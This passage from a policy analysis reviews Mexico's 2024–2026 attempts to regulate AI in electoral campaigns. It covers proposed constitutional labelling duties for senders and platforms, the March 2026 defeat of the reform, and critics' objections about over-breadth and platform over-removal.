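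### Was Congress waiting for a general AI law?

Legislators have repeatedly proposed broader AI rules, and some have wanted to give Congress an explicit power over AI first. Eruviel Ávila Villegas's constitutional bill on AI and emerging technologies appears in Gaceta Parlamentaria (2025) for 11 August 2025. A month later, Gaceta Parlamentaria's *Anexo II-1-7* (2025) listed a bill to let Congress pass laws on AI by amending Article 73, which sets out Congress's powers.

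The Senate worked on general laws on AI in parallel. In December 2025 the Green Party (PVEM), an ally of Morena, presented a bill covering the public and private sectors (Senado de la República, *Ley General Para El Uso Y Control De La Inteligencia Artificial*, 2025). Another Senate proposal followed in April 2026, after ten months of consultations with experts. According to El Cronista, it would have made the use of AI for political or electoral manipulation "contrary to democratic principles" one of the most serious offences. That wording would have covered much more than unlabelled party advertising, and "manipulation" is hard to apply to campaigns because they exist to influence people.

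By the summer of 2026 the majority was treating AI as a priority. Cuarto Poder's *Morena se prepara para legislar sobre la Inteligencia Artificial* reports that Sheinbaum opened a debate on regulation and that the Morena deputy Claudia Rivera Vivanco then urged her colleagues to start committee work on her own bill. Ricardo Monreal, Morena's leader in the Chamber of Deputies, had said in the spring that a special session might take up AI. In July he named AI one of five priorities for September, according to El Imparcial's *Diputados alistan cinco reformas prioritarias para septiembre* (2026).

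On 6 August his deputy leader, Gabriela Jiménez Godoy, presented another amendment to Article 73, according to Vanguardia's *Presentan iniciativa para facultar al Congreso a legislar en materia de IA* (2026). She says in Riviera Maya News' *Morena Unveils Constitutional Reform to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* that none of the AI bills filed since 2023 had advanced. In mid-September the plan was still to pass the constitutional reform before legislating, according to La República's *Cámara de Diputados de México reconoció regulación de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026).

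Waiting for the new power may explain some of the delay in 2026, but it is a weak explanation for earlier failures, because the amendments listed here came more than a year after the bills of early 2024. Congress also didn't need a new power to regulate campaign material, since Article 73 already lets it pass general laws on parties and electoral processes, such as the LGIPE. A general AI law might have included common definitions and a technical agency, but Congress could have required parties to label synthetic videos without either.

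### The 2026 constitutional proposal

On 1 February 2026, Infobae (2026) reported that Sheinbaum's electoral reform would regulate AI in campaigns, as her commission on the reform had suggested. The government's slides of 25 February, Presidencia de la República's *Iniciativa de reforma constitucional en materia electoral* (2026), listed AI as one of ten points and promised to ban bots on social networks.

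The bill that reached the Chamber of Deputies on 4 March had a narrower AI paragraph, without the ban on bots. Cámara de Diputados' *Análisis Técnico Preliminar* (2026) sets out the proposed wording, which would have gone into the part of Article 41 that deals with political propaganda. It had three elements:

- Senders would have had to label all content "related to electoral processes" that they had modified or altered with AI "or any other technology".
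- Broadcasters and digital platforms would have been responsible for identifying unlabelled content, preventing its spread and warning about it.
- A later law would have set the responsibilities, measures and penalties.

The sender's duty was wider than the one the Tamaulipas group had proposed. It was not limited to parties or audiovisual material, so in principle it covered a citizen who shared an altered photograph. The platforms' duty was an even larger change, because they would have had to act when the sender was anonymous, which the Tamaulipas text did not require of anyone. The platforms' duty would have been hard to apply to private messages, since a service such as WhatsApp can't read the encrypted messages it carries.

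The bill went to the committees on constitutional matters and on electoral reform, and the full chamber rejected it on 11 March. A constitutional amendment needs two thirds of the votes, or 334 if all 500 deputies take part. Morena, the PVEM and the Labour Party (PT) together held 364 seats, but the PVEM and PT voted against the bill along with the opposition.

Integralia attributes the two smaller parties' opposition to other parts of the package, which threatened their survival. The bill would have changed how voters elect the 200 deputies chosen by proportional representation, abolished the 32 Senate seats filled that way and cut the formula for public party funding by a quarter. It would also have reduced daily broadcasting time during elections from 48 to 35 minutes. *Reformar para dominar* (Juárez Gámiz, 2026) points out that this reduction could have hurt Morena's own allies, because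 most of the parties' share of that time depends on their previous vote.

Deputies rejected the package as a whole, so the vote doesn't show how many of them opposed the AI paragraph. If Sheinbaum had proposed labelling separately, as an amendment to the general electoral law (LGIPE), it might well have passed, because it would have needed only a simple majority and would not have threatened her allies' seats.

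The replacement reform, known as Plan B, did not mention AI. It appeared on 23 April in Diario Oficial de la Federación's *Decreto por el que se reforman los artículos 115* (2026), and limited the size of town councils, the budgets of state legislatures and the pay of electoral officials. The LGIPE decree of 2 June did not mention AI either.

### Objections to the wording

Electoral lawyers and academics criticised the proposal. Their arguments came too late to explain what happened to the 2024 bills, but several apply to any labelling law.

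Zavala argues that the text covered both too much and too little. Because it applied to every modification, a campaign would have had to label a video after correcting the lighting, removing a blemish from a face or raising the resolution. But the words "modified or altered" arguably didn't cover a video that AI had generated from scratch, since there was no original to alter. Zavala considers the reply that generative models build their output from existing data and so alter it in a sense, but he doubts that the drafters had this in mind and notes that foreign laws usually mention generation and alteration separately. The European Union and Brazil also make exceptions for edits that don't affect how people perceive reality. Zavala thinks the proposal's main deficiency, though, was that it didn't consider disinformation as a whole, in which deepfakes are one technique among others such as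 slanted presentation and figures taken out of context.

If almost everything carried a label, the label could also stop being informative. Juárez Gámiz thinks people would come to see labels as normal, and that the real problem is deception, whatever the tool. Alba Betancourt (2026), in *Reformar para dominar*, fears instead that so many labels would make voters distrust all campaign material. She adds that AI lets campaigns improve video quality cheaply, so the law should distinguish technical improvements from uses that invent a reality.

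The more serious objection is that platforms would have a reason to remove anything doubtful, because they could be fined for leaving unlabelled content online but not for removing a lawful post. María del Carmen Alanis, a former president of the Electoral Tribunal, calls this the risk of "over-removal". Alanis Figueroa (2026) argues in *Regulación de la inteligencia artificial y libertad de expresión en procesos electorales* that it would be particularly harmful in elections, because the inter-American human rights system gives political speech extra protection. Alba Betancourt says that platforms already block legitimate material under copyright takedown rules. Removing one candidate's videos on mere suspicion could make the contest unfair.

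According to Alba Betancourt, the committee report justified labelling by citing the risk of deepfakes and manipulated information in campaigns. Supporters could also argue that the Constitution only needed to state the principle and that the later law would supply the exceptions. This is a reasonable reply to the complaint about trivial edits, and Zavala himself thinks the paragraph's position in Article 41 pointed to political propaganda rather than to all content. The argument is weaker on platforms. An ordinary law could have created a quick appeal for people whose posts a platform had removed, as Alba Betancourt suggests, but it could not have cancelled a constitutional duty to prevent the spread of unlabelled content.

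Zavala also objected to putting the rule in the Constitution, because the technology changes quickly and amendments are hard to pass. That objection would not apply to a bill to amend the LGIPE. The objection about trivial edits would apply to any bill that required a label for every use of AI. It applies to the Tamaulipas text, although the words "edited or generated" also cover wholly synthetic content. The Tamaulipas text put no duty on platforms, so it gave them no new reason to censor. The criminal-law bills did not require labels, but they also raised a free-expression problem, because a comedian who cloned a candidate's voice could have been prosecuted.
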